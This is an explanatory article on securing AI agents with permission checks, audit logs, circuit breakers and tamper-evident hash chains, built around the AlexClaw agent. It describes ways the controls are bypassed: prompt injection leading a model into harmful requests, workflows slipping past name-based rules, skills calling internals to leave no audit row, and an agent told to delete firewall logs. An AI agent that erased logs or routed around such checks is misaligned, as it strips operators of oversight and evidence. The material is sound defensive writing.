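# Logging permission checks and tripping circuit breakers on skill failures in AI agents

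## Skills, permission checks and circuit breakers in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can take actions as well as produce text. The model acts by calling skills, which are named, packaged capabilities such as fetching a web page or sending a message. Many developers call them tools. The model only writes a request containing a skill's name and some inputs. Ordinary software then decides whether to carry out the request and, if it approves, runs the code and returns the result. The operator, who is the person or team that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does, can put controls between the request and the action.

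One such control is the permission check, in which software tests whether a caller may take an action at that moment, before the action runs. A policy engine outside the model makes this check by applying written rules. Its refusals are called denials, and it records its decisions in an audit log, a lasting record that the agent does not write. The other control is the circuit breaker, a switch around a single skill. It stops calls to the skill after too many failures and later allows a trial call to test whether the skill has recovered. A skill's failure rate is its failed calls divided by all its completed calls over a stated window.

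Permission checks deal with whether an action is allowed, and circuit breakers with whether a skill works. People confuse the two because both can stop a skill call. If an agent tries to mail a customer list to an unknown address, the operator has a permission problem, even if the mail skill works perfectly. If the mail server has been down for an hour, the operator has a reliability problem, even if every message was allowed. A call can also go wrong when the agent has permission and the server accepts the message, but the message goes to the wrong customer. A call that reports success but has the wrong effect is a silent failure, which neither control is designed to catch.

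Permission denials and open circuit breakers limit the damage while something is going wrong. Afterwards, the operator needs to find the faulty part and have evidence of what happened that does not depend on the agent's own account. For that, the operator has to read the audit log alongside the transcript, which is the full record of the messages, skill calls and results in one agent run.

### Where the two ideas come from

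Permission checks are much older than language models. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that sits between programs and data and controls access. It must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. These requirements are still useful for evaluating an agent's policy engine.

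Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle, which they called complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They also discussed compromise recording, the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism for preventing one. They had doubts about this idea because an intruder who gets into a computer may also be able to erase the record, whereas a broken lock is harder to hide.

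The circuit breaker comes from a different field, the operation of large websites. Michael Nygard described it in *Release It!* (2007), by analogy with the electrical device that cuts the current before a faulty appliance can start a fire. A program that keeps waiting on an unresponsive remote service ties up its own resources, then its callers start waiting too, and the failure spreads. Nygard proposed wrapping the remote call in a component that counts failures and, past a threshold, immediately blocks further calls without trying the service.

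A reference monitor is designed for callers that may be hostile, and its refusal stands until somebody changes the rules. A circuit breaker's refusal expires by itself because breakers are designed for accidental failures. If an operator relies on a breaker to hold back a misbehaving agent, the breaker will let the agent try again after a few minutes.

### A small agent as a worked example

AlexClaw is an open-source personal agent that Alessio Battistutta publishes under the Apache 2.0 licence. It watches news feeds, code repositories and calendars for one owner and reports over chat. It has permission checks and circuit breakers and documents both, so it is a convenient example for following a call. It is also a small project, and is more useful for illustrating how the parts fit together than how well they perform.

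AlexClaw runs skills in several ways. According to its *Architecture Overview*, a deterministic pattern-matcher routes the commands that the owner types in chat, without using a model. Workflows follow steps that the owner has laid out in advance. A model picks the skills only in the route that most resembles an agent in the usual sense, which AlexClaw's *Reasoning Loop* describes as an autonomous cycle of planning, executing and evaluating.

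### One skill call, from request to result

Suppose the owner has added a skill called `news_digest`, which fetches a page and has a model summarise it. The skill is invented, but the system around it is AlexClaw's. The owner gives the agent the goal of summarising this morning's security advisories.

The model receives the goal and descriptions of the skills on a whitelist, and returns a plan. Before anything runs, software checks that each step names a skill on the whitelist. If a step fails, the software rejects it and asks the model to plan again, with the error added to the prompt. The planner makes this refusal, not the policy engine. Going by AlexClaw's description of its records, the refusal would appear among the reasoning session's errors. An operator who counts only the denials in the audit log would probably miss a model that keeps asking for skills it is not allowed to use.

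Next the model prepares the concrete input, and the call enters what Battistutta calls the standard security stack. In the order in which he lists the parts, the software:

1. checks the whitelist again and looks the skill up in a registry;
2. creates a token, a signed pass that lists what this one execution may do;
3. hands the skill to an executor, which runs it in a separate process;
4. applies the circuit breaker;
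5. cleans the output of text that looks like hidden instructions to the model.

If the breaker is open, the skill's code never runs.

The most important permission checks happen while the skill is running. `news_digest` calls the surrounding system through a fixed set of functions, and AlexClaw's *Skill API Reference* lists the permission each function needs. Fetching the page needs `:web_read` and summarizing it needs `:llm`. If the skill's author declared both permissions, the requests go through. If the code then tries to save the summary to the agent's memory but the author didn't declare `:memory_write`, the policy engine blocks the request and writes a row to the audit log.

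For skills that the owner has added, the agent appears to check the circuit breaker before permissions, the reverse of the textbook order. One skill call can log several permission decisions, but a call blocked by an open breaker should log none, because the code that requests permission never runs. An audit log with few entries therefore doesn't mean that the agent was idle. A permission denial in the middle of a run can also surface as an ordinary skill error, which the breaker may then count as a sign that the skill is broken.

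The skill returns either a success with a result or an error with a reason, according to AlexClaw's *Writing Custom Skills*. In the reasoning loop, the model then scores the output from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, usability and progress towards the goal. An average of 3.5 or more counts as good, from 2 up to 3.5 as partial, and below 2 as failed. Fixed rules determine the next step when it is obvious, and otherwise the model chooses it.

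By this point the call has left traces in several places:

| Moment in the call | Where the record goes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Each phase of the reasoning loop | `reasoning_steps` table | Prompt, raw response, skill name, input, output, scores, decision, duration, errors |
| Each permission decision | `auth_audit_log` table | Caller and its type, permission, allow or deny with the reason, time |
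| Each skill execution | `skill_outcomes` table | Timing, a snapshot of the output, metadata |
| The breaker opens or closes again | Telegram message to the owner | Notice of the change |

The `reasoning_steps` table is the nearest thing to a transcript. It holds the run's actual inputs and outputs, along with scores a model assigned to its own work. Battistutta warns that small local models tend to rate their own output favourably, so a row marked "good" is weak evidence that the skill worked.

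The audit log's listed fields identify the caller and the permission but not the content of the request, and some permissions are broad. For example, `:web_read` covers both the functions that fetch pages and `http_post`, which sends data out. A logged approval of `:web_read` could be for a harmless page fetch or for an upload of the owner's notes to a stranger's server, and the operator can find out which only from the transcript or the skill's code.

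### Three kinds of caller, checked differently

For each check, the policy engine collects the caller's identity and type, the permission being checked, how deeply the call is nested inside other skills, and any token it carries. AlexClaw's *Agent Authorization Layer* sorts callers into three types, and the type determines how much checking takes place.

The policy engine applies every check to dynamic skills, which the owner adds while the system is running. It refuses a call if skills have called other skills to a depth of more than three, or if the call's token lacks the required permission. It then applies the owner's rules, which can cap the number of calls in a time window or forbid an action at certain hours. It also refuses any permission that the skill did not declare in its own code.

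The token limits what a skill can do by calling another skill, which the declared list cannot do. For example, `news_digest` may read the web and call a model, and it might call a second skill that may read the web and write to memory. If the second skill kept all its permissions, `news_digest` could write to memory through it. AlexClaw narrows the token at each such handover, so the second skill would be able only to read the web. The system signs each token with a secret key, and a skill that edited its own token would break the signature. The engine refuses a call whose token lacks the required permission, but it lets a call with no token move on to the remaining tests, which weakens the protection a little.

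The second type is outside clients, which are other AI programs that reach AlexClaw over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A client first authenticates with an access key. According to AlexClaw's *MCP Policy Enforcement*, the policy engine then applies its rules before the skill starts, which is the standard order, and logs both approved and refused calls. The rules mostly remove access rather than grant it, so a client with a valid key can call any skill that no rule blocks.

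Outside clients can also get around a rule that blocks a skill by name if they run a workflow that includes the skill. A rule with the pattern "notify" stops an outside client from directly calling the skill that sends Telegram messages. But the engine compares the pattern only with the name of what the client requested, so a workflow called "morning digest" does not match, even if its last step is that same Telegram skill. The MCP rules do not apply to the steps inside the workflow. Battistutta's examples include a rule that blocks every workflow for outside clients, and an operator who wants to keep those clients from using a blocked skill would need that rule or something like it.

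Core skills, the third type, ship with the system and skip the whole procedure. According to the documentation, they take a "fast path" and are always allowed, with no policy evaluation. This is because the developer wrote them, the owner chose to install the system, and checking trusted code takes time. But trusted code can still be given a harmful request. The core skills include one that makes web requests and others that work with the owner's calendar and task lists, and in the reasoning loop a model writes their inputs. If an attacker's web page leads the model to write a bad request, the skill will carry it out. The main safeguard is the whitelist, which limits which skills the model may use but not what it may do with them.

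This clearly departs from complete mediation, and it may also leave calls out of the audit log. According to AlexClaw's *Security Overview*, the system logs authorization decisions with caller, permission and outcome, but it is much less clear whether a call that skips evaluation produces a decision to log. If it doesn't, an owner whose workflows use only built-in skills could have a nearly empty audit log even when the agent is very busy.

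Dynamic skills can also bypass the permission checks, though not by design. They run in the same virtual machine as the policy engine, which does not isolate modules from one another. Code that calls the system's internals directly skips the permission checks and so leaves no audit row. In AlexClaw's *Dynamic Skill Sandbox*, Battistutta calls the permission system "a trust boundary, not a hard sandbox". He thinks this is acceptable when a single owner controls which code is loaded, and the owner has to approve each upload with a one-time passcode.

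The newest description of AlexClaw restricts dynamic skills to an allowlist of calls, which closes much of the security hole. It also adds a component that writes new skills from a stated goal. If such a skill stays within the allowlist and a preset group of permissions, it loads immediately without a code from the owner, so a person reviews less of what gets loaded.

### The breaker around each skill

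AlexClaw gives every skill its own breaker, so failures in the news reader do not disable the calendar. According to AlexClaw's *Workflow Engine*, a breaker opens after three failures in a row and lets one test call through five minutes later. The owner chooses whether a workflow halts, skips the step, or uses a fallback skill when a skill's breaker is open. If it skips the step, the workflow can finish without having run every step. If it uses a fallback, different code runs, possibly with different permissions, and the pattern of approvals in the audit log changes for a reason unrelated to permissions.

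The project's documentation is inconsistent about what trips the breaker. The sandbox documentation says breakers "track failure rates per skill", while the workflow documentation and the project's Elixir Forum announcement, *AlexClaw*, both give three consecutive failures. A skill that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds has a failure rate of two thirds, which almost any rate threshold would catch, but it would never trip a breaker that requires three consecutive failures. The consecutive rule is probably the correct one, since the specific number appears in two places and "rates" may just be loose wording. The breaker module's code would settle the question, and operators should check it before relying on the breaker to catch a skill that fails most of the time.

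The circuit breaker wraps skills in workflows and in the reasoning loop. The documented path for a direct call from an outside client goes from access key to policy engine to token to skill, and does not include the breaker. If the documented path is complete, an outside program can keep calling a skill that AlexClaw has already switched off for its own use.

The reasoning loop also has a threshold of three. It stops pursuing a goal after three consecutive failures, counted across the session rather than per skill. Three different skills failing once each could plausibly end a session while every breaker stays closed, so an operator cannot conclude from a "stuck" run alone that any particular skill is broken.

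## Recording every permission decision

An audit log contains only the permission decisions that software made and recorded. AlexClaw's log is incomplete because its core skills skip the policy engine, and code that calls the system's internals directly adds no row to the log. An operator who wants a complete log has to decide where to put the check before deciding what each record contains.

### Where to put the check

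A permission check can run in four places between the model's request and its effect: inside each skill, in the agent framework that calls the skills, in a proxy in front of the skills, or at the target system, such as a mail server or payment service.

A permission check inside a skill is close to the action, and the skill's author knows what each input means. But every author has to write their own check and logging. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes current agent frameworks in which authorization checks are scattered across individual tools and logging is inconsistent. A forgotten check is also hard to notice because it produces no error or log record.

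An agent framework is the library that runs the loop and calls the skills. It usually has one function that looks up the requested skill and runs it, so a single check there covers every call the model requests. The framework also has the run and user details that the record must include. But skills often run in the same process as the framework, so once a skill has started, its code can open a network connection without going back through the check.

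A proxy is a separate program that requests pass through on their way to the skills. One proxy can serve several agents built on different frameworks, and a misbehaving skill can't easily modify it. It has less information about the run, so the framework has to send the run and user identifiers with each request. It also misses actions that don't pass through it, such as a skill deleting a local file.

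Every route goes through the target system, because a refund has to reach the payment service to have any effect. But the target usually identifies callers only by an access key, so if ten agents share a key, its log doesn't show which one made a request. Its permissions also tend to be coarse. A restricted key from the payment company Stripe can limit an agent to certain operations, but it doesn't determine whether a particular refund should go to a particular account.

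For actions that reach other systems, the best arrangement is probably a proxy that holds the only access keys. If a skill bypasses the proxy, the target system rejects its request because it has no key. Local actions need both a check in the framework and a sandbox that limits what running code can access.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that where the permission check runs doesn't affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the model cannot influence the policy. He describes three placements (inside the application, in a local proxy and in a central gateway) but tested only the first. Making every such call pass through the check is hard when one of the skills is a command shell, because a single approved command can start a script that sends twenty requests, and the log will contain only one decision. Shah and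 Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a detailed logging design but list unlogged side channels among its unsolved problems.

The second condition matters because a model that can edit the list of approved accounts can add an attacker's account and then pay it. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy content that came from a model, even if the model drafted it long before the run. Progent, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia review, is less strict. It lets a model draft and update the rules but requires approval for changes that widen access.

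The recording code also has to surround the check. In one of Yu's examples, a function has several protective layers, with authorization listed first and the audit trail last. If the layers run in that order and authorization refuses a call, the audit layer never runs, so the denial is never logged. Yu's audit layer writes entries before an action, after it and on error, so it would record the refusal if it were the outermost layer.

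### What three frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. He looked for a fixed rule that checks the argument values after the model requests a skill and before the action runs. None of the three had such a check by default. Shah and Kathrotia cite this result as evidence that framework defaults lag behind the access controls researchers have proposed.

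All three frameworks did control which skills the model could use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. An agent that may issue refunds passes this check whatever account number it supplies. The frameworks' descriptions of valid input don't help much, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's. The software then uses its own authority to carry out a request that an attacker shaped. Security researchers call this a confused deputy.

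LangChain's default code looks up the skill by name and runs it with the model's input. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it. A logger attached there would record calls but no permission decisions, because the default code makes none. When a model requests a nonexistent skill, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result and raises no security event. The Stripe toolkit limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and to the scope of its key, but within those limits it passes on the amounts, customers and redirect addresses the model supplies.

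Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. He then ran the same request through his own control, ScopeGate, which refused it because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list.

ScopeGate first looks for the skill in the policy, then checks restricted arguments against lists of allowed values and any amount against a ceiling. Some actions also need an idempotency key, an identifier that helps prevent an action from running twice. ScopeGate refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error. It refused all 48 handmade attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that saw the reasons for earlier refusals and adapted over 40 rounds. An early prototype had let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number") because a simple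 comparison with the ceiling failed to exclude it.

The perfect scores call for some caution because the same person wrote the control and the tests. The finding about the frameworks is easier to verify, since anyone can read the code that runs between the model's request and the skill's execution. That finding applies to the defaults in particular versions of public code. Developers can add approval steps, and Stripe's remote servers may make further checks that could not be audited.

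Missing checks matter more when models are easy to mislead. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which hostile instructions presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. The scenarios are his own, so the exact rates may not carry over to other deployments.

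### One record, field by field

Suppose an operator has put a value check in front of a refund skill. A triage agent passes a customer's case to a refund agent, which tries to send 40 euros to an account that the operator has not verified. The check could write this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.412Z",
  "run_id": "run-7f3a",
  "agent_id": "refund-agent",
  "user_id": "u-2291",
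  "delegation": ["u-2291", "triage-agent", "refund-agent"],
  "skill": "issue_refund",
  "skill_version": "2.3.1",
  "permission": "payments:refund",
  "arguments": {
    "amount": 40,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "destination": "hmac:9f2c41d0"
  },
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "destination_not_verified",
  "rule": "refund-destination",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-01.3",
  "decided_by": "policy_engine",
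  "call_id": "call-b81e"
}
```

The names and values are invented. Each field is there because the operator will otherwise be unable to answer some question:

| Field | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| `time` | Did this happen before or after the policy changed, or the customer complained? |
| `run_id` | What else did the agent do in this run, and which transcript covers it? |
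| `agent_id` | Which agent should the operator stop or repair? |
| `user_id` | For whom was the agent acting? |
| `delegation` | Did the user call this agent, or did another agent hand it the task? |
| `skill` and `skill_version` | Which code was about to run, and did the trouble start with an update? |
| `permission` | What kind of access did the call need? |
| `arguments` | Which account, file or address was involved? |
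| `decision` | Did the check let the call proceed? |
| `reason` | Was the account wrong, the amount too high or the approval out of date? |
| `rule` and `policy_version` | Which rule produced this decision, and what did it require on that day? |
| `decided_by` | Did a written rule, a person or an error handler decide? |
| `call_id` | If the check approved the call, what happened next? |

Monitoring is less accurate when logs omit times and approvals. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that ran existing agent transcripts through a monitor for forbidden sequences of actions. The transcripts rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Without a record of who had approved what, it could do little more than flag risky types of action.

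The delegation chain lets the operator compare the permissions at each handover. If the refund agent had a permission that the triage agent lacked, the operator should find out where it came from. A record that named only the last agent would make it look as if the refund agent had started the task.

Reasons should be short, fixed codes, because free text changes whenever a developer rewords an error message. For Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of agents, Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* lists stable codes such as `expired_token` for failed logins. It warns that the agents' reasons for authentication failures come straight from error messages and are less stable, and it advises operators to build alerts on the fixed codes first.

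If people approve some of the actions, the record also needs an identifier for each approval and a count of its uses. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may use the same approval more than once. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which this happened even though the system issued a new single-use token for every attempt. Each token was valid, so only a count of the original approval's uses would reveal the repetition.

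The outcome belongs in a second record with the same `call_id`, since the software makes the decision before the skill runs. A denial should have no outcome record. An approval without one needs an explanation, such as a crash before the skill finished.

### Why allowed actions belong in the log

Logging approvals as well as denials lets an operator calculate what fraction of an agent's requests the policy engine refused. Suppose an agent gets 20 denials in a day. If it made 40 requests, the policy engine refused half of them, and something is probably wrong with the agent or the rules. If it made 20,000, the policy engine refused one in a thousand. Some operators log only denials, because those look like the interesting events, so they can't tell these cases apart from the log.

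A log that records only denials leaves out the calls that actually ran. When an agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person, the harm comes from a call that the policy engine allowed. If an operator learns on Friday that an account on the approved list belongs to a fraudster, they need the records of allowed refunds to work out how much money has gone there since Monday.

Recording every permission decision need not take much storage, although volume is the usual objection. If an organisation runs 1,000 agents, each makes 500 permission checks a day, and each record takes 1 KB, the log grows by 500,000 records and 0.5 GB a day. That is about 180 GB a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop drive. The 1 KB estimate is generous, since the example above takes about half that without its line breaks, and records of actions in Shah and Kathrotia's test software averaged 711 bytes.

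Writing the records also takes little time. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 22 microseconds to check and record an action, or about 11 seconds of processing a day for all 500,000 checks. They measured simple fixed checks, and a system that uses another model to judge each call would be far slower. Storage is mainly a problem for screenshots. They estimate that archiving the screenshots from a thousand recorded steps takes between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. The audit log can hold a pointer to each image, with the images stored separately.

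*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests keeping only a 10% sample for routine monitoring of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. That is enough to estimate costs or common errors, but an operator searching a permission log sampled at that rate would have only a one in ten chance of finding the record of a particular payment. Operators should therefore sample performance data but record every permission decision.

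Privacy is the stronger objection. Arguments can contain names, addresses and whole documents, and a log that copies them becomes another store of sensitive data. Solace avoids this by never writing arguments to its audit log. But the log can then show only that an agent used the mail skill, not whom it wrote to.

A compromise is to treat each argument according to what an investigator would need. The example record keeps the amount and currency as they are, because a rule may depend on them. It replaces the account number with a keyed hash, a code that software computes from the value and a secret key. The same account always gives the same code, so the operator can see that six refunds went to one account without seeing its number. An ordinary hash offers less protection, because an attacker could hash every plausible account number and look for a match. With a keyed hash, an address with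 one wrong letter gives a completely different code, so the operator can't tell from the codes that two addresses are nearly the same. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers and a separate store with restricted access for text that a reviewer may need in full.

The record should also show which fields were removed or replaced. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine, not an AI agent. According to its *Decision Logs*, operators can write rules that remove or replace fields before the software sends a record to storage. The finished record lists the affected fields, so a reader can tell whether a password was deleted or was never in the request.

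### What current systems record

Existing systems cover different parts of the example record. The table compares Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Open Policy Agent, and the records Solace writes when it decides whether to allow access to a tool.

| | Claude Code | Open Policy Agent | Solace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | User and session | Client address, plus any identity in the request | User |
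| Arguments | Only if the operator turns them on | Whatever the caller submits, unless a rule removes it | Never |
| Basis for the decision | General source, such as settings or a person's answer | Policy version, and rule names if the rules have them | Permissions that the caller held or lacked |
| Link to the outcome | Shared call identifier | Decision identifier that the caller can reuse | No shared call identifier among the listed fields |
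| Allowed calls | Recorded | Recorded, unless a drop rule or rate limit discards them | Recorded at the "debug" level |

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code exports detailed permission events only if the operator turns on a setting. A second setting controls whether the events include arguments. When it is off, permission events identify any tool on a user-configured outside server only as `mcp_tool`, so the operator can see that Claude Code allowed an outside tool but not which one.

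Claude Code distinguishes a person's one-time approval from a standing one, and a refusal from a dismissed prompt. Its label for automatic decisions, `config`, is much vaguer. According to Anthropic, it covers project settings, company policy, command-line options, inherently safe tools and several other sources, and the event doesn't identify which applied. It also covers cases where the permission request itself failed. An operator who finds a surprising `config` approval has to reconstruct the settings in force at the time.

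A program may also log different events depending on how it is run. A bug report on GitHub describes a version of Claude Code that wrote result events but no decision events when it ran without an interactive user. The reporter rated the impact as low because result events also contain the decision. But Claude Code writes no result event for a call it refuses, so denials in those runs would have produced neither kind of event. Anthropic's current documentation describes decision events for such runs, which suggests a later version fixed the problem.

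Open Policy Agent keeps the best record of the policy itself, including the exact version. It has no built-in concept of agents, so the framework has to put the run, the user and the delegation chain into each request. Operators can also easily discard records they need to count all permission checks. The documentation's first example of a rule for discarding records, for instance, removes a whole class of approvals.

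Solace could lose its records of approvals because it logs denials as warnings but approvals as debug messages, which many production systems leave out to save space. Its audit log has no level setting of its own, so an operator who hides debug messages would probably lose the approvals too. Solace writes a separate record at a higher level when a tool finishes, so the operator could still count the calls that ran. But if one user had several calls to the same tool in progress, the operator would have to guess which permission decision belonged to which call.

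Claude Code sends its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs report about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI are meant to give different products the same field names, but they are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. An operator who builds alerts on these field names should note which version of the conventions the names follow.

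The conventions include an agent's name and version and the arguments of its tool calls. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they suit a developer looking for a faulty version better than an auditor who needs to know who authorized the agent. Shah and Kathrotia tested the effect of such gaps on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. With records in the OpenTelemetry format, they detected 23.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless runs. With their own, fuller records, they detected 98.3% and raised no false alarms. The faults closely match the fields their format adds, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary use. The false alarms are more informative because they came from missing approval records, a weakness the replayed transcripts shared.

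Other groups are trying to fill the gap. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a project for the Kubernetes server platform, would record which rule decided each call and whether the rule allowed or denied the call. A Microsoft telemetry library has its own record type for safety checks, which includes the target, the decision and the policy. The two designs are separate and use different field names. For now, an operator who wants the full example record in OpenTelemetry has to add custom fields for the delegation chain, the rule and the policy version.

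## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and available

An operator may not read a permission record until months after the policy engine wrote it. The record must still exist then, and the operator needs some reason to believe nobody has changed it. Both depend mostly on who can write to the log and where the operator keeps copies.

### Why the agent must not write the log

The policy engine should write the audit log because it makes the decisions, and the agent should have no write access to the log. If the agent wrote the records, a model's misinterpretation of its task would carry over into them, and an attacker who had taken over the agent could log anything.

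*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do although the insider does not. The agencies recommend isolating agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

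Removing write permission from the agent's account isn't enough, because the agent may reach the log in other ways. If it has a command shell that runs under the same account as the policy engine, it can edit any file that the policy engine can. A skill that manages databases may be able to delete the log's table. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to turn logging off. The policy engine therefore needs its own account, preferably on another machine, and the log store should let that account add records but not change or delete them.

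The agent still supplies some of the log's content, because the model writes the arguments. If the log is a text file with one record per line, a model could put a line break in an argument, followed by text that looks like another approval. A standard JSON library prevents this by encoding the line break.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, goes further and has a single component make the decisions and keep the log. Agents can only propose changes. A "meta-agent", which despite its name applies a fixed list of rules, accepts or rejects each proposal and writes exactly one record for it, including the reason for any refusal. In Sterling's example, one agent requests $45,000 from a $100,000 budget and another requests $60,000. If they act independently, both can spend at once, and a shared log would contain two reasonable-looking entries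 that add up to $105,000. The meta-agent checks requests against the whole budget, so it accepts one and refuses the other.

### A hash chain on three records

An administrator or an intruder may still be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software computes each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash, so even a small change to a record changes its hash.

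Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. Suppose the log holds three approved refunds of 40, 900 and 25 euros. To get each record's hash, the rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The first record has no previous hash, so the rule uses 0 instead.

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
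| 1 | 40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | 900 | 7 × 40 + 900 = 1,180 | 180 |
| 3 | 25 | 7 × 180 + 25 = 1,285 | 285 |

Now someone changes the second refund from 900 to 90. When the operator recalculates its hash, the result is 7 × 40 + 90 = 370, which doesn't match the 180 in the log. The forger could replace 180 with 370, but then the third record's hash should be 615 instead of 285. If the forger recalculates every later hash too, the chain is consistent again and the edit can't be detected from the log alone.

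Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes record 3, the two remaining records still match their hashes, and the log looks as if the third refund never happened. An operator who had noted somewhere else that the last hash was 285 would catch both the deletion and the recalculated chain. The latest hash therefore has to be stored where people with access to the log can't change it.

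The toy rule would be useless in practice because it gives refunds of 900 and 1,900 the same hash. Real systems hash the whole record with functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The software has to put the fields in a fixed order and format before hashing, because otherwise a database that rearranged them would change the hash and cause a false alarm.

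The software can also use keyed hashes, so that a forger without the key can't recalculate the chain. This helps against an administrator of the log store, but not against someone who controls the policy engine, which needs the key to write records. Anyone who can delete records can still cut off the end of the log.

The organisation in the earlier storage example writes 500,000 records a day, or about 350 a minute. If it copies the latest hash to another system once a minute, an intruder could remove up to about 350 recent records without detection. Copying the hash after every record would take only 16 MB a day, at 32 bytes per hash.

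The operator needs a second copy of the records as well as a hash chain, because the chain can't restore anything. If an intruder deletes the whole log, the saved hash shows only that a log existed. The copy should ideally be in storage that prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking a single record in a hash chain can take a lot of work. To show in December that a refund from January is still in the log, the operator has to recalculate every hash since then. An outside auditor who wants to repeat the check needs all the records from that period, including those of other customers.

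A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the log holds records A, B, C and D. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, then hashes those together to get a single hash, the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and AB. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result with the hash of D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and checks that the result equals the root. The auditor never sees A, B or D. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a year's log of 180 million records needs at most 28 hashes, or less than 1 KB.

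A similar list of hashes can prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order. The public logs that help browsers detect fraudulent website certificates use Merkle trees for both purposes.

The auditor still needs a root that the operator can't replace. Otherwise an operator who wanted to hide a payment could rebuild the tree without it and hand over a new root. An outside witness prevents this by checking that entries have only been added to the log, then signing each new root together with the time. The witness sees only hashes, so it learns very little about what the agent did. A customer, an auditor or a timestamping service could be the witness. A second server under the same administrator is a poor witness, because one stolen password could let someone change both. Several witnesses who compare roots can also catch an operator who shows different versions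 of the log to different people.

For a small personal agent this is probably excessive. Emailing the day's last hash to an account that the agent can't open gives most of the benefit.

### Missing and false records

Hash chains and Merkle trees can show that a record was altered, but not that the software left one out or wrote a false one. If AlexClaw's core skills never produce permission records, a hash chain over its log will still pass every test. If a bug makes a policy engine log a denial and then let the call through, the chain will protect the false record along with the true ones. Sterling's proof has a similar limit. It covers the meta-agent's decisions, but some of them depend on outside information that the surrounding software has to record correctly.

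Numbering the records helps the operator find some missing ones. If record 4,118 comes straight after 4,116, a record went missing between the policy engine and the log store. But an action that bypassed the policy engine never got a number, so the operator can find it only by comparing the log with what happened in the target systems.

Accurate records can mislead too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The actions run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate" and delay detection. Every record could be true, because the agent made each request and had permission to. The hash chain would also pass verification, which might make an investigator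 less suspicious. The agencies recommend narrower permissions and several independent monitoring systems whose results operators can compare with the logs.

They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up. In another of their scenarios, an agent keeps using old approvals after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The log of such a system might contain one approval for thousands of later calls.

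### When the log cannot be written

If the disk fills up or the connection to the log store fails, the policy engine can approve a call but can't record it. It can either refuse calls until logging works again or let them through unrecorded.

The main reason to stop when logging fails is that an attacker may have caused the failure. If the agent keeps working without a log, anyone who can fill the disk can use the agent without leaving a record. But if the agent always stops, an attacker can easily shut it down by filling the disk, and people may depend on its work. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a person in uncertain situations, and also that they keep some functions running when others fail. Neither recommendation is specific to logging, but an operator can follow both by choosing how the agent responds to a logging failure for each type of action.

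| Action | Response when logging fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment, delete data or send a message | Stop | The operator may be unable to undo it and would have no record |
| Read confidential data | Stop | A leak can't be reversed and may leave no other trace |
| Read a public page with a skill that can't upload data | Continue | A missing record does little harm |
| Raise an alarm or disconnect a hacked computer | Continue | Waiting could do more harm than a missing record |

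Emergency actions are the hardest case, because an attacker could disable the log and then trigger one. The operator should write a short list of emergency actions in advance. If the model classified them instead, hostile instructions could cause it to classify a payment as an emergency action.

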